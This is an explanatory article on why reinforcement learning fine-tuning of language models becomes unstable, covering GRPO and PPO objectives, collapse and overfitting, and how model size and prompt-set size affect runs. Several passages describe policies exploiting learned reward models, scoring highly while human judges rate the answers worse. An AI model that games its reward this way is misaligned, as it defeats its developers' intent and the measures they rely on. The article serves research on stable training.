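# Instability and inconsistent results in reinforcement learning fine-tuning of language models, and the role of model size and number of training prompts

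## What reinforcement learning fine-tuning does, and what an unstable run is

A language model is pretrained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a very large body of text. Reinforcement learning fine-tuning comes after pretraining. The model writes answers to prompts, a person or program scores them, and an optimiser changes the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. Developers use the method to make models follow instructions and, increasingly, to improve their mathematics and programming.

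Reinforcement learning fine-tuning is hard to run reliably. A run can improve for a while and then break down, and two runs of the same recipe can end with different scores. Some practitioners suspect that the risk of these problems is greatest when a large model trains on few prompts. Testing this requires understanding what happens inside a training step and defining each type of failure.

### One training step

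The model being trained is called the policy. It assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the text so far. A prompt is the text the model receives before it answers, and the prompt set is all the distinct prompts in a run. A rollout is one complete answer sampled from the policy.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), sets out a step that most later recipes follow with small changes:

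1. Draw a batch of prompts from the prompt set.
2. Freeze a copy of the current policy and sample a group of rollouts from it for each prompt.
3. Score every rollout.
4. Turn the scores into advantages. An advantage is how much better a rollout scored than some baseline.
5. Update the weights once or several times, raising the probability of tokens in rollouts with positive advantage and lowering it for the rest. Then sample again from the changed policy.

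The DeepSeekMath run used about 144,000 questions, 64 rollouts per question, answers of at most 1,024 tokens and a learning rate of one millionth, with a single weight update per batch. A reward model, which is a second network trained to grade answers, produced the scores. Many current runs instead use a verifiable reward, in which a program checks the final answer or runs unit tests and usually returns 1 or 0.

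The baseline in the fourth step makes individual updates less noisy without changing their average direction, as long as it does not depend on the individual answer. Without it, training on an easy prompt would make everything the model wrote more likely, good or bad. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), the older method, takes its baseline from a value network, an extra model that predicts the expected reward and is often as large as the policy. GRPO has no value network and uses the average score of the group of rollouts on the same prompt as its baseline.

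### The objective, and what holds the policy back

Sampling is expensive, so it is tempting to make several updates from one batch of rollouts. After the first update, though, the rollouts come from a policy that no longer exists. The importance ratio measures the gap. For token $o_t$ in an answer to prompt $q$ it is

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})},$$

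the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, built PPO around this ratio. With $A_t$ for the advantage, PPO maximises the average over tokens of

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big).$$

Clipping replaces any ratio below $1-\varepsilon$ or above $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearer limit. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, for a token that had probability 0.10 at sampling, the objective rewards raising the probability only up to 0.12 if the rollout was good, and lowering it only to 0.08 if the rollout was bad. Because the objective takes the smaller of the clipped and unclipped terms, clipping doesn't limit the correction when a probability has moved in the wrong direction. If the token from the bad rollout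 has risen to 0.30, for example, its ratio is 3, the unclipped term is smaller, and the full correction applies. This helps undo such moves, but it also lets a single token with a very large ratio dominate an update.

Schulman and colleagues tested how much clipping matters by running variants of the objective on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three random seeds each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at 0.2 gave an average score of 0.82. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the average was −0.39, because the trained policy did far worse than random on one task.

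GRPO keeps the clipped term and adds a penalty for leaving a reference policy, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning began:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t}\Big[\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)-\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\Big].$$

Here $G$ is the number of rollouts in the group, $|o_i|$ is the length of rollout $i$ in tokens, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, set to 0.04 in the DeepSeekMath run. The KL distance, $D_{\text{KL}}$, measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. (Its usual name is KL divergence, but "distance" avoids confusion with runs that diverge.) Clipping limits the movement within one batch, but thousands of small steps could still add up to unlimited drift, so the KL penalty acts on the total drift since the start of training.

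Software has to use sampled tokens to estimate the KL distance between the policy and the reference model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the common estimate, which is the log of the token's probability under the policy minus the log of its probability under the reference. This can be negative for a single token. If the reference gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the policy gives it 0.25, the estimate is −0.69, even though the policy has moved away from the reference. GRPO's estimator is never negative. It divides the reference's probability by the policy's, then subtracts the log of that ratio and 1, which gives 2 − 0.69 − 1 = 0.31 for the same token.

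In a recipe with one update per batch, such as DeepSeekMath's, the ratio is exactly 1 at the update, so clipping has no effect. This holds only if the sampling and training software compute the same probability for every token, and in practice they often do not.

The last basic quantity is entropy, $-\sum_v \pi(v)\log \pi(v)$, which measures how widely the policy spreads probability over the possible next tokens $v$. It is 0 when one token has all the probability and 0.69 when two tokens share it equally. A policy with entropy near zero writes almost the same answer every time, so training has almost no different answers to compare. PPO can include a bonus for higher entropy so that the policy keeps sampling varied answers.

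### Eight rollouts on one prompt

Suppose the policy answers a mathematics problem eight times and gets it right twice. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so the mean is 0.25. For 0/1 rewards with $k$ correct out of $G$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, which here is $\sqrt{12}/8 = 0.433$. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so each correct rollout gets $(1-0.25)/0.433 = +1.73$ and each wrong one gets $(0-0.25)/0.433 = -0.58$. Every token in a rollout receives the same value, regardless of how much it contributed to the answer.

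If only one of the eight rollouts is correct, its advantage rises to +2.65 and the other seven each get −0.38. The update for that prompt then reinforces only the correct rollout, including any wrong argument it used to reach the right answer.

When all eight rollouts are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the group produces no update. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved a more general result. For right-or-wrong rewards, a prompt's GRPO update equals the difference between the average gradient directions of its correct and incorrect rollouts, multiplied by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. That standard deviation is largest when the group is evenly split and zero when all rollouts get the same reward. If the policy solves a prompt with probability $p$, a group of $G$ rollouts produces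 no update with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. At $G = 8$, that is under 1% for a prompt the policy solves half the time and 66% for one it solves 5% of the time. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of groups that produce no update at 44%.

A batch can thus hold much less information than its size suggests. DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, discards unanimous groups and samples replacements.

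### Four outcomes that papers run together

"Unstable" and "collapsed" cover several different events in the literature. The table separates them by what someone watching the run would see.

| Outcome | Training reward | Score on unseen prompts | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence | Erratic or falling, sometimes to zero | Usually falls too | Loss, gradient size or KL distance shoots up |
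| Collapse | Sharp fall without lasting recovery; a learned reward model can hide it | Falls | Answer length or entropy often shifts abruptly |
| Overfitting | Holds or rises | Falls | The gap between the two scores widens; other curves can stay smooth |
| Run-to-run spread | Rises in every run | Ends at different levels | Nothing abnormal in any single run |

Divergence means that updates or outputs go out of control, and collapse means that performance is lost. One often leads to the other. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes a run of Google's small Gemma 4 E2B model in which training accuracy and the reward for correct formatting both fell to zero while the loss and the gradient spiked. A second attempt with the same seeds for the model and for data preparation did not collapse, so fixing those seeds was evidently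 not enough to guarantee the same outcome. The paper's results come from the second attempt. Published results can leave out failures like the first one, and this recipe would look dependable if the paper had not described that failure in an appendix.

A definition of collapse needs a threshold, because reward curves are noisy and many drops are temporary. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026), a study of training models to reason more briefly, counts a run as collapsed when the average reasoning length falls below a set limit (500 tokens on the MATH-500 benchmark) and accuracy stays at least 5% below its peak for 200 consecutive steps. Other tasks would need different numbers, but requiring a lasting drop in accuracy is sensible for any task. One configuration, which rewarded brevity only in correct answers, collapsed midway through training with one initialisation but not with another.

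Without such a threshold, a single period of poor performance is hard to classify. In the safety-training runs of *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), one run on a Llama model dropped to a safety score of 0.429 shortly after step 100. Another dropped to 0.530 and finished below its starting score, which is much closer to the strict definition of a collapse. With two seeds per setting, the paper does not establish whether the large drops came from the model that judged the answers, the seed or both.

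A model can overfit without the run becoming unstable. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, held the total amount of training fixed and varied how often each problem was repeated. Up to 25 repetitions did not significantly harm performance on held-out problems, but at 100 the model overfitted. Someone monitoring only the training reward could miss this.

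Spread without failure is the easiest of the four to mistake for a real effect. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) noticed that runs with the same KL penalty but different seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL distances from the starting model. They left error bars off their human evaluations because they had no estimate of the largest source of variance, the randomness between training runs. In one comparison, human judges preferred a summariser trained with 60,000 human labels over one trained with 30,000 only 40% of the time. The extra labels probably did not make the model worse, but there was no way to tell from one run of each.

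### Why errors feed on themselves

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate a fixed set of answers. *TMS* (2026) describes this as a target distribution that stays the same while the policy changes, whereas in reinforcement learning the policy generates the answers, so their distribution changes with it. This makes a bad update harder to correct in reinforcement learning, because the damaged policy generates the next batch, while in supervised fine-tuning the next batch still contains good answers, and training on them moves the model back toward them.

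The silent-group formula shows how a bad update can remove much of the training signal needed to recover from it. Suppose one update cuts the success rate on typical prompts from 50% to 5%. With eight rollouts per prompt, the share of groups that carry no signal rises from under 1% to 66%. At a success rate of 1%, it is 92%. Large batches soften the effect because a few groups will still contain a success, which is one reason some runs recover from dips.

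Reinforcement learning is similarly fragile in control tasks outside language. *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles* (2026) reports an experiment on a simulated running robot in which a PPO run collapsed after a single spike in the learning rate and never recovered. Two other algorithms, SAC and TD3, had reached comparable scores and kept learning despite the same spike. Both learn from stored past experience, which is consistent with the feedback explanation, but they also differ from PPO in other ways.

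Developers accept the risk because training works better on fresh data, meaning answers generated by the model as it trains. *DeepSeekMath* compared two simple methods that fine-tune a model on its own correct answers, the first using answers from the initial model and the second using answers from the current model. They performed about equally early in training, but later the second was clearly ahead on both benchmarks.

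The feedback loop is stronger if the reward also comes from the model. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) studies training in which a rollout earns reward for agreeing with the majority of the model's own answers. In the paper's mathematical model, problems share parameters, so a disturbance common to all of them can grow faster than the model being trained settles on an answer to each. In a small Transformer, removing the direction shared by the problems prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. Collapse became more likely with more training problems, contrary to the suspicion that small prompt sets cause instability. This result does not carry over directly to runs with an outside check on the answers, but it is a reason not to assume that more prompts are always safer.

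A reinforcement learning run also has more parts that can fail, because it has to coordinate generation, scoring and training, often across several models. Small errors in numerical precision or in copying weights between components can lead to stalled reward, rising KL distance or divergence. *MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes faults of this kind from large runs on Huawei's Ascend chips. Many appear only after prolonged training. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found that disagreement between sampler and trainer can by itself make a run unstable.

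### History: from human feedback to verifiable rewards

Early work used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the policy is trained to raise the reward model's score. Ziegler and colleagues did this in 2019 with a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They subtracted a KL penalty from the reward, partly to keep the policy within the range of text where the reward model was reliable. Without the penalty, a model trained for positive sentiment produced strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly". A fixed penalty gave very different KL distances from seed to seed, so in some runs they adjusted the penalty continuously, by up to 2% per step, to hold the distance near a target.

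One of their accidents shows the difference between a software fault and instability. A bug flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. The model kept writing fluent English, but all of it was sexually explicit, the kind of text the human judges had rated lowest. Training didn't break down, and the researchers, who were asleep, found the problem only after the run had finished.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, scaled the approach to 6.7 billion parameters with a KL coefficient of 0.05. They used the KL penalty to keep entropy up, so that the policy would not settle on a single style of answer, and to keep answers close to those the reward model had seen. As they optimised harder against the reward model, human judges at first liked the summaries more and then liked them less, until the reward model's scores were inversely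 related to human preference. This is an argument for early stopping, but their main runs had a fixed length of one million sampled answers. Ziegler and colleagues (2019) had also fixed the length in advance, at two million.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, found that penalty coefficients of 0 and 2 gave poor results and that values around 0.01 to 0.02 gave the best ones.

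Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, examined the parts of PPO separately on 7-billion-parameter models. In their plain PPO runs, the reward rose and the loss settled, but people and GPT-4 judged the answers to be no better. The policy had found patterns that the reward model scored too highly, a failure they call pattern collapse. The useful warning signs were longer answers, growing KL distance and falling perplexity (which is lower when the model assigns higher probability to its own text). Several modifications stabilized training for a time, but only a penalty on KL distance or on entropy kept it stable for long, and they judged the KL penalty critical. Anthropic had earlier reported no significant effect from a KL penalty, but used a coefficient of 0.001, a fiftieth of the 0.05 that Zheng and colleagues used, so the two findings conflict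 less than they seem to.

Verifiable rewards removed part of this problem, because a unit test stays accurate even when the policy's style drifts. In multi-turn programming runs reported by *Beyond Binary* (2026), training against a learned reward model collapsed after about 190 steps, while two methods that scored code by executing it kept improving. Many recipes also drop the KL penalty, since they no longer need it to keep a reward model accurate. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), for example, omits it to encourage exploration and rewards only correctness. Dropping the penalty removes the only term in the objective that limits total drift.

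*Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (YSS, Ren and colleagues, 2026) still describes training with verifiable rewards as prone to collapse, and reports a sharp rise in entropy alongside collapse across models and datasets. The problem is now that the policy stops working, rather than that the reward becomes meaningless.

The runs have also grown, most clearly in answer length. The 2019 policies wrote 24 tokens for a story continuation and at most 75 for a summary. DeepSeekMath allowed up to 1,024, and by 2026 an average below 500 could count as a symptom of collapse. A single right-or-wrong reward now applies to all of those tokens. Researchers can still keep the best checkpoint from before a crash, but *M-GRPO* (2025), which uses self-supervised rewards, calls this manual selection impractical for continuous training.

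## Choosing the training prompts: how many, how varied, how often repeated

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained their main model on a single prompt, and training did not fail. This suggests that a small prompt set is not enough on its own to make a run unstable.

### Training on one problem

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model with extra pretraining on mathematics, using GRPO and a right-or-wrong reward. They copied one problem 128 times to fill a batch and sampled eight rollouts per copy, so every step produced 1,024 answers to the same question. On MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems, the score rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on all 1,209 problems in the pool they had drawn the problem from also gave 73.6%. Averaged over six mathematics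 benchmarks, the score rose from 17.6% to 35.7% with one problem and to 35.9% with the pool.

To choose the problem, they first trained on all 1,209 problems for 500 steps and ranked them by how much the model's accuracy on each one varied during training. The 73.6% comes from the problem ranked 13th. The ranking did not matter very much, since 12 of the 14 problems they tried singly raised the MATH-500 score by at least 28 points. The two exceptions were a problem with a wrong reference answer and one that was too hard for the model, so the model almost never earned a reward on either.

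In the top-ranked problem, about wind pressure on a sail, the last step is to take the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.7, but the reference answer is 12.8. The untrained model gave 12.7 in 57.8% of 128 sampled answers and 12.8 in 6.3%. At a success rate of 6.3%, about 59% of eight-rollout groups have the same reward for every answer and produce no update. The other groups, around 52 of the 128 copies of the problem, contain both rewarded and unrewarded answers, which provides plenty of training signal to start learning from.

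Training accuracy came close to 100% before step 100, yet test scores kept rising. With the 13th-ranked problem, the six-benchmark average rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. The model still had errors to learn from, because at a success rate of 99%, about 8% of groups contain a wrong answer, or about ten of the 128 copies of the problem at each step. A small entropy bonus also kept the answers varied. Without this bonus, Wang and colleagues saw little improvement on the sail problem after step 150.

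After about 1,400 steps of training on the sail problem, or 1.4 million sampled answers, the policy's reasoning on that problem turned into multilingual gibberish with the correct calculation mixed in. The same happened after about 1,800 steps of training on the 13th-ranked problem. The paper calls this overfitting, but it does not meet the definition used here, because performance on unseen problems had not fallen. At step 1,860, the policy trained on the sail problem scored 74.0% on MATH-500 and wrote normal answers to the test problems.

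### How much of the gain was format correction

The untrained model had a lot of room for easy improvement, because it put a final answer in the required box on only about 60% of MATH-500 problems and about 40% of its responses ended in repetition. To measure how much this mattered, Wang and colleagues replaced the correctness reward with a format reward given for any answer the checker could read, right or wrong. Training on the sail problem alone with the format reward raised the MATH-500 score to 65.4%, compared with 72.8% for the correctness reward at the checkpoint with its highest average score. The format reward therefore reproduced four-fifths of the correctness reward's gain on MATH-500 (29.4 of 36.8 points) and two-thirds of its gain across the six benchmarks.

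Training did more than "format correction", however. When a second model judged whether the right answer appeared anywhere in each response, boxed or not, the untrained model scored 35.8%, almost exactly the checker's figure. So the untrained model rarely lost credit for leaving a correct answer unboxed. In many responses it never reached the right answer, and training got it to finish.

The same correction accounts for most of the gain from the full pool, where the format reward alone gave 65.0%. This weakens the finding that one problem does as well as 1,209, because both runs mostly taught something that needs hardly any data. A test that depends less on format might show a difference between them. Subtracting the format-only score leaves 7.4 points for the sail problem and 8.6 for the pool.

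These headline scores are also a poor measure of stability, because they come from the best checkpoint of each run, chosen by its results on the test benchmarks. A run that peaked and then collapsed would get the same score as one that held its peak. The training curves are more informative, and those for other models give some support to the suspicion about small sets. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B had already learned long reasoning by imitating a larger model. When trained on one problem, it began to degrade after about 100 steps, but with 4 or 16 problems it kept improving for longer. Its best averages were 44.3% with one problem, 46.8% with 4, 47.9% with 16 and 49.1% with the full pool. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct began to degrade before step 200 with almost every set. However, training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on one problem was steadier than training it on the pool.

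### From 8 prompts to 6,000

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) first removed every problem that the model solved either never or always in 16 attempts. Unlike Wang and colleagues, who looked for good problems, they then drew theirs at random from each level of difficulty, in sets of 8, 32, 64, 512 and 2,048. They recorded when each run saturated, meaning the first step at which the training reward reached 99% of its maximum.

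Trained on eight mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B saturated after 302 steps, by which point it had gained 29.7 points on MATH-500. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct saturated after 55 steps, with a gain of 10.8 points. For the Qwen models, the number of prompts barely affected scores in mathematics and science, but it did affect results when the training problems were about graphs, a subject that is rare in pretraining text. Llama needed at least 512 prompts to improve meaningfully on unseen problems.

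Llama failed even though its answers were more varied than Qwen's. The models differed in their reasoning. Another language model judged the rollouts and found that many of Llama's correct answers in mathematics came after reasoning that did not support them; Llama had memorised the answers. Rahman and colleagues then fine-tuned the base version of Llama on worked reasoning for 43,500 problems before reinforcement learning, and it made modest gains from eight prompts. The gains were much larger when the model was also pretrained further on mathematics. The number of prompts a run needs thus depends heavily on what the model learned beforehand, and a threshold measured on one model can be badly wrong for another.

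The number of prompts a run needs also depends on how many rollouts it samples per prompt. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, studied how to divide a fixed budget of rollouts between prompts per batch, rollouts per prompt and number of updates. With 6,000 prompts and a large enough budget, performance improved up to 512 rollouts per prompt. With 500 prompts, 256 rollouts per prompt worked best; at 512, the policy overfitted and its reward on held-out problems fell.

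More rollouts show more accurately which answers work on the prompts in the set, but they add no new problems to it. A run also starts repeating a smaller set much sooner. At 32 prompts per batch, the setting in many of these experiments, it gets through 500 prompts in 16 steps and 6,000 in 188. A sampling budget that suits a large set can therefore be excessive for a small one. Cheng and colleagues describe overfitting in this comparison, with no sign of divergence.

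Large prompt sets also have a drawback, because an update that helps with one problem can hurt another. Cheng and colleagues found that some problems the model could already solve 30% to 60% of the time had a success rate close to zero by the end of training. At equal compute, 128 rollouts per prompt spread the improvement more evenly than 8 did. Enlarging the prompt set while cutting rollouts per prompt to keep compute fixed may therefore produce a policy that is better at some problems and worse at others.

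### Easy prompts against mixed prompts

In *Learning from Less*, Bauer, Walshe and colleagues (2026) report a run on 100 prompts that did break down. They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on three kinds of problem that a program can generate and check: counting numbers that meet a list of conditions, finding structures in graphs, and tracking objects that move on a grid. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller number of added ones, here about 100 million. Runs lasted 300 steps for the counting and graph problems and 1,000 for the grid problems.

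A problem's difficulty rating depended on how many of ten language models solved it. Problems that at least two-thirds of the models solved counted as easy. The easy training sets contained only easy problems, and the mixed sets contained roughly equal shares of easy, medium and hard problems. The table shows each trained model's accuracy on a test covering all three levels.

| Training set | Counting | Graphs | Grid |
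|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 31.3% | 29.4% | 26.1% |
| 100 easy | 21.9% | 33.3% | 49.9% |
| 100 mixed | 44.2% | 29.1% | 56.6% |
| 200 easy | 40.0% | 32.9% | 56.7% |
| 200 mixed | 43.4% | 32.7% | 54.3% |
| 500 easy | 44.2% | 36.5% | 53.1% |
| 500 mixed | 35.5% | 34.0% | 55.7% |

Training broke down in the run on 100 easy counting problems. Reward on held-out problems reached 0.89 at step 150 but fell to 0.59 by step 300, while the gradient spiked to more than 850 times its usual size. The model ended up worse than it was before training. The runs on 100 mixed counting problems and 200 easy ones stayed stable. Both 100-prompt runs repeated their prompts equally often, so neither the number of prompts nor the repetition can fully explain the breakdown.

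Bauer and colleagues conclude that varied difficulty can substitute for a larger set, and suggest a minimum of between 100 and 200 easy prompts for stable training. The evidence for such a specific threshold is thin, because they ran each configuration once and only one of 18 runs broke down this way. A single failure may not recur, as with the collapsed Gemma run, which succeeded on a second attempt. The pattern also did not appear in the other two tasks. Training on 100 easy grid problems went without trouble. On graph problems, the 100 mixed prompts gave the worst results, because harder graphs need longer answers and many rollouts hit the 2,048-token limit before giving one.

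Easy prompts could plausibly destabilize this particular recipe. In addition to scoring correctness, the counting reward added up to 0.10 for a well-formatted answer and subtracted a little for long reasoning. Suppose all eight rollouts on an easy prompt are correct, seven earn 1.10, and one earns 1.05 because it used a slightly different format. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group, so that one rollout gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it were the only wrong answer of the eight. As the policy masters a set of easy problems, more of its groups look like this, and trivial differences affect the updates as strongly as errors would. In the breakdown itself, correctness fell while the format held up. Such updates could cause this, but the experiment did not trace the breakdown to them.

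In the table, the 500-prompt mixed set has counting accuracy nearly nine points below that of the 100-prompt mixed set, probably because the run was too short. The number of steps was fixed, so each of the 500 problems was seen a fifth as often, and the reward on held-out problems was still rising when training stopped. The lower accuracy is therefore not good evidence against large sets.

### Why few or similar prompts lower entropy

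A run on a small prompt set can have good average accuracy even as the policy's outputs lose most of their variety. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems and on smaller subsets. To get sets of similar problems, they grouped the collection into 1,000 clusters, using the model's internal representation of each problem, and kept every problem in the largest clusters. The smallest set had 616 problems from nine clusters. For comparison, they drew random sets of the same sizes.

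They sampled 64 answers to every test problem. In the table, average accuracy is the share of all answers that were correct, and Pass@64 is the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the 64. Both are means over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training problems | Average accuracy | Pass@64 | Final entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 20.4% | 68.4% | – |
| About 17,000 | 44.1% | 74.4% | 0.118 |
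| 1,246 similar | 44.0% | 72.0% | 0.086 |
| 1,246 random | 44.1% | 75.1% | 0.090 |
| 616 similar | 45.1% | 69.6% | 0.024 |
| 616 random | 41.2% | 71.8% | 0.029 |

Training on 616 similar problems gave slightly higher average accuracy than training on the full set of 17,000. But entropy fell to a fifth of the full-set value, and Pass@64 ended barely above its value before training. The policy had become much better at producing its usual answer but had almost none of the extra coverage that training on the full set brought. The small set would therefore be a worse choice for anyone who plans to sample many answers and keep the best, or to continue training from this checkpoint.

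This happens because the policy samples its likely tokens most often, so those tokens receive most of the increases in probability from positive advantages, and the alternatives become less likely. A small set repeats the same prompts, and each repetition pushes the policy further in the same direction. Similar prompts have much the same effect even when none is repeated exactly, because the same phrases and methods answer all of them. Varied prompts call for different continuations, so training pushes the policy less toward any one of them.

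The effect is far from proportional to set size. Entropy was still around 0.09 to 0.10 with 2,500 problems, and dropped steeply between 1,246 and 616. Entropy also doesn't account for accuracy. The two sets of 616 ended with nearly equal entropy, but the less varied set had an average accuracy 3.9 points higher. This may be because the largest clusters contain the kind of problem most common in the benchmarks. Each set has only one score, so variation between runs could also explain some of the gap. Jin and colleagues found that the correlation between entropy and performance depended strongly on the task, so low entropy is a better indicator of lost variety in the model's outputs than of the final score.

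### When fewer prompts are safer

Small sets can also be more stable when the reward comes from the model's own outputs. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) rewarded each rollout for agreeing with the majority answer in its group, the kind of reward that Ding analysed. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems from the same 17,000-problem collection. Every run lasted 600 steps of 32 prompts, so the model trained on each problem in the smallest set 600 times and on each problem in the largest about once.

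The runs on 32 and 128 problems stayed stable, but those on 512 or more collapsed, with agreement among the rollouts rising as their correctness fell. He and colleagues repeated the runs on 32, 128 and 512 problems with three seeds. None of the runs on 32 problems collapsed, and all of those on 512 did, so this result is much firmer than the single breakdown on easy counting problems.

Their hypothesis is local overfitting. With 32 problems, the policy can converge on an answer to each through small changes that don't affect its other behaviour. When there are many problems, it can satisfy the reward only through changes that affect all its behaviour and destroy its general ability. Consistent with this, the KL distance from the starting model after 600 steps was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. He and colleagues also built a set of 32 problems on which the majority answer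 was nearly always wrong. The policy converged on the wrong answers, but its scores on two competition benchmarks still improved.

The one-problem experiments partly support this. The policy wrote gibberish on its training problem but normal solutions elsewhere, so the damage stayed local. But the same training raised its MATH-500 score by 38 points, so the benefits extended to other problems. He and colleagues also saw transfer when they trained on single problems with a wrong majority answer, as the policy's answers to two unseen problems changed from wrong to right. The harm from overfitting might be local, but the policy cannot be learning only isolated facts.

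The breakdown on 100 easy counting problems is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis, because accuracy on separate test problems fell below its starting level even though the set was small and the reward was accurate. A small set evidently doesn't guarantee that damage stays contained. The boundary between 128 and 512 prompts doesn't seem general either. Rahman and colleagues used the majority reward with 1,024 prompts, and although most of their models collapsed or failed to improve, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved in both mathematics and science.

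Another possible explanation is that the runs on 32 problems stayed stable because they had almost nothing left to learn from. Once all the rollouts on a problem agree, they all earn the majority reward and that problem stops producing updates. Every step in these runs covered the entire set, and the rollouts soon agreed. In a larger set, the policy keeps meeting problems on which its answers differ, so the updates continue, and giving the same answer to every question earns reward on all of them. Rahman and colleagues observed something close to this in Qwen2.5-3B trained on science questions, which improved for a while and then collapsed after 500 steps as the policy converged on a single output. Ding's finding that collapse depends on a direction shared by all problems is consistent with this explanation.

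The two explanations could be tested by comparing a small-set run with a large-set run after both have processed the same number of groups whose answers disagree. If unanimity protects small sets, the two runs should look alike. If local overfitting protects them, the small-set run should still be safer. None of these studies made that comparison. Under either explanation, the result gives little reason to prefer small sets when a program checks the answers, because giving the same answer to every question then earns almost no reward.

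### Prompts that are distinct but hardly different

The nine clusters in the 616-problem set show that a count of prompts can overstate their variety. The problem is worse when training an agent, a model that acts over many turns by using tools or moving through a simulated environment. One recorded session of 20 turns can supply 20 prompts, each containing the session up to a given turn. All 20 are distinct, but each adds only one turn to the prompt before it.

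A hundred such sessions yield 2,000 prompts from only 100 starting situations. One pass through this set uses each session 20 times, so a limit on how often each prompt repeats would miss most of the repetition. Updates are also noisier than the batch size suggests when a batch contains several prompts from one session, because their rollouts tend to succeed or fail together and push the same tokens in the same direction.

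Shared prefixes can also hide the resulting overfitting. A random split may put turn 9 of a session in the training set and turn 10 in the validation set, so the validation score partly measures memorization. The fix is to split the data by session, count repeats by session, and either spread each session's prompts across different batches or keep only a few of them. The same applies to mathematics problems that a program generated from one template by changing the numbers.

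### Choices when setting up a run

Filtering prompts by difficulty, measured on the model to be trained, is usually the improvement that takes the least compute. Rahman and colleagues kept problems that the model solved between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts, which removes most of the prompts that would produce only unanimous groups. This filter takes 16 rollouts per problem and goes out of date as the policy improves, so it has to be repeated during a long run.

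Labels are also worth checking, particularly in a small set. When Wang and colleagues changed the answer to the sail problem to 4, which is wrong but which the model could learn to give, MATH-500 accuracy reached only 57.0%. An absurd number did less harm, at 64.4%, because the model never produced it and so could not learn it. Errors mattered much less in the pool of 1,209 problems. With random wrong answers on 60% of the problems, the six-benchmark average fell only from 35.9% to 34.6%. With wrong answers on 90%, it fell to 31.2%, below the 35.0% from training on the sail problem alone.

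Mixing difficulties is worthwhile if the hard problems are within reach. Cheng and colleagues trained on 5,000 problems that their base model had failed in all of 128 attempts, and the policy lost much of its ability on easier ones. Replacing half the set with moderately difficult problems largely prevented this, though performance on the hard problems fell slightly. Adding very easy problems, which the model already solved 60% to 90% of the time, did not help and sometimes hurt. Based on the graph results of Bauer and colleagues, the token limit must also leave room for complete answers to the hard problems. Otherwise the extra difficulty mostly produces truncated rollouts.

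When a program can both write and check problems, adding new tasks or environments is a better remedy for repetition than carefully scheduling the old ones. For example, Bauer and colleagues' counting generator varies the operation, the range of numbers and the number of steps. Learning can also carry over between subjects. Training on eight graph problems raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.0 points, although some of that gain may again be format correction. However, all these studies trained on one subject at a time. The idea that using several environments in one run would keep entropy higher and training steadier is therefore an extrapolation from the results on similar and varied problems.

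Limits on repetition should account for the number of answers sampled per prompt as well as the number of passes through the set. Tan and colleagues found that up to 25 repeats of each problem did little harm. But 25 passes produce 200 answers to each problem with 8 rollouts per prompt, and 12,800 with 512 rollouts. The overfitting at 500 prompts and 512 rollouts suggests that the second case is riskier.

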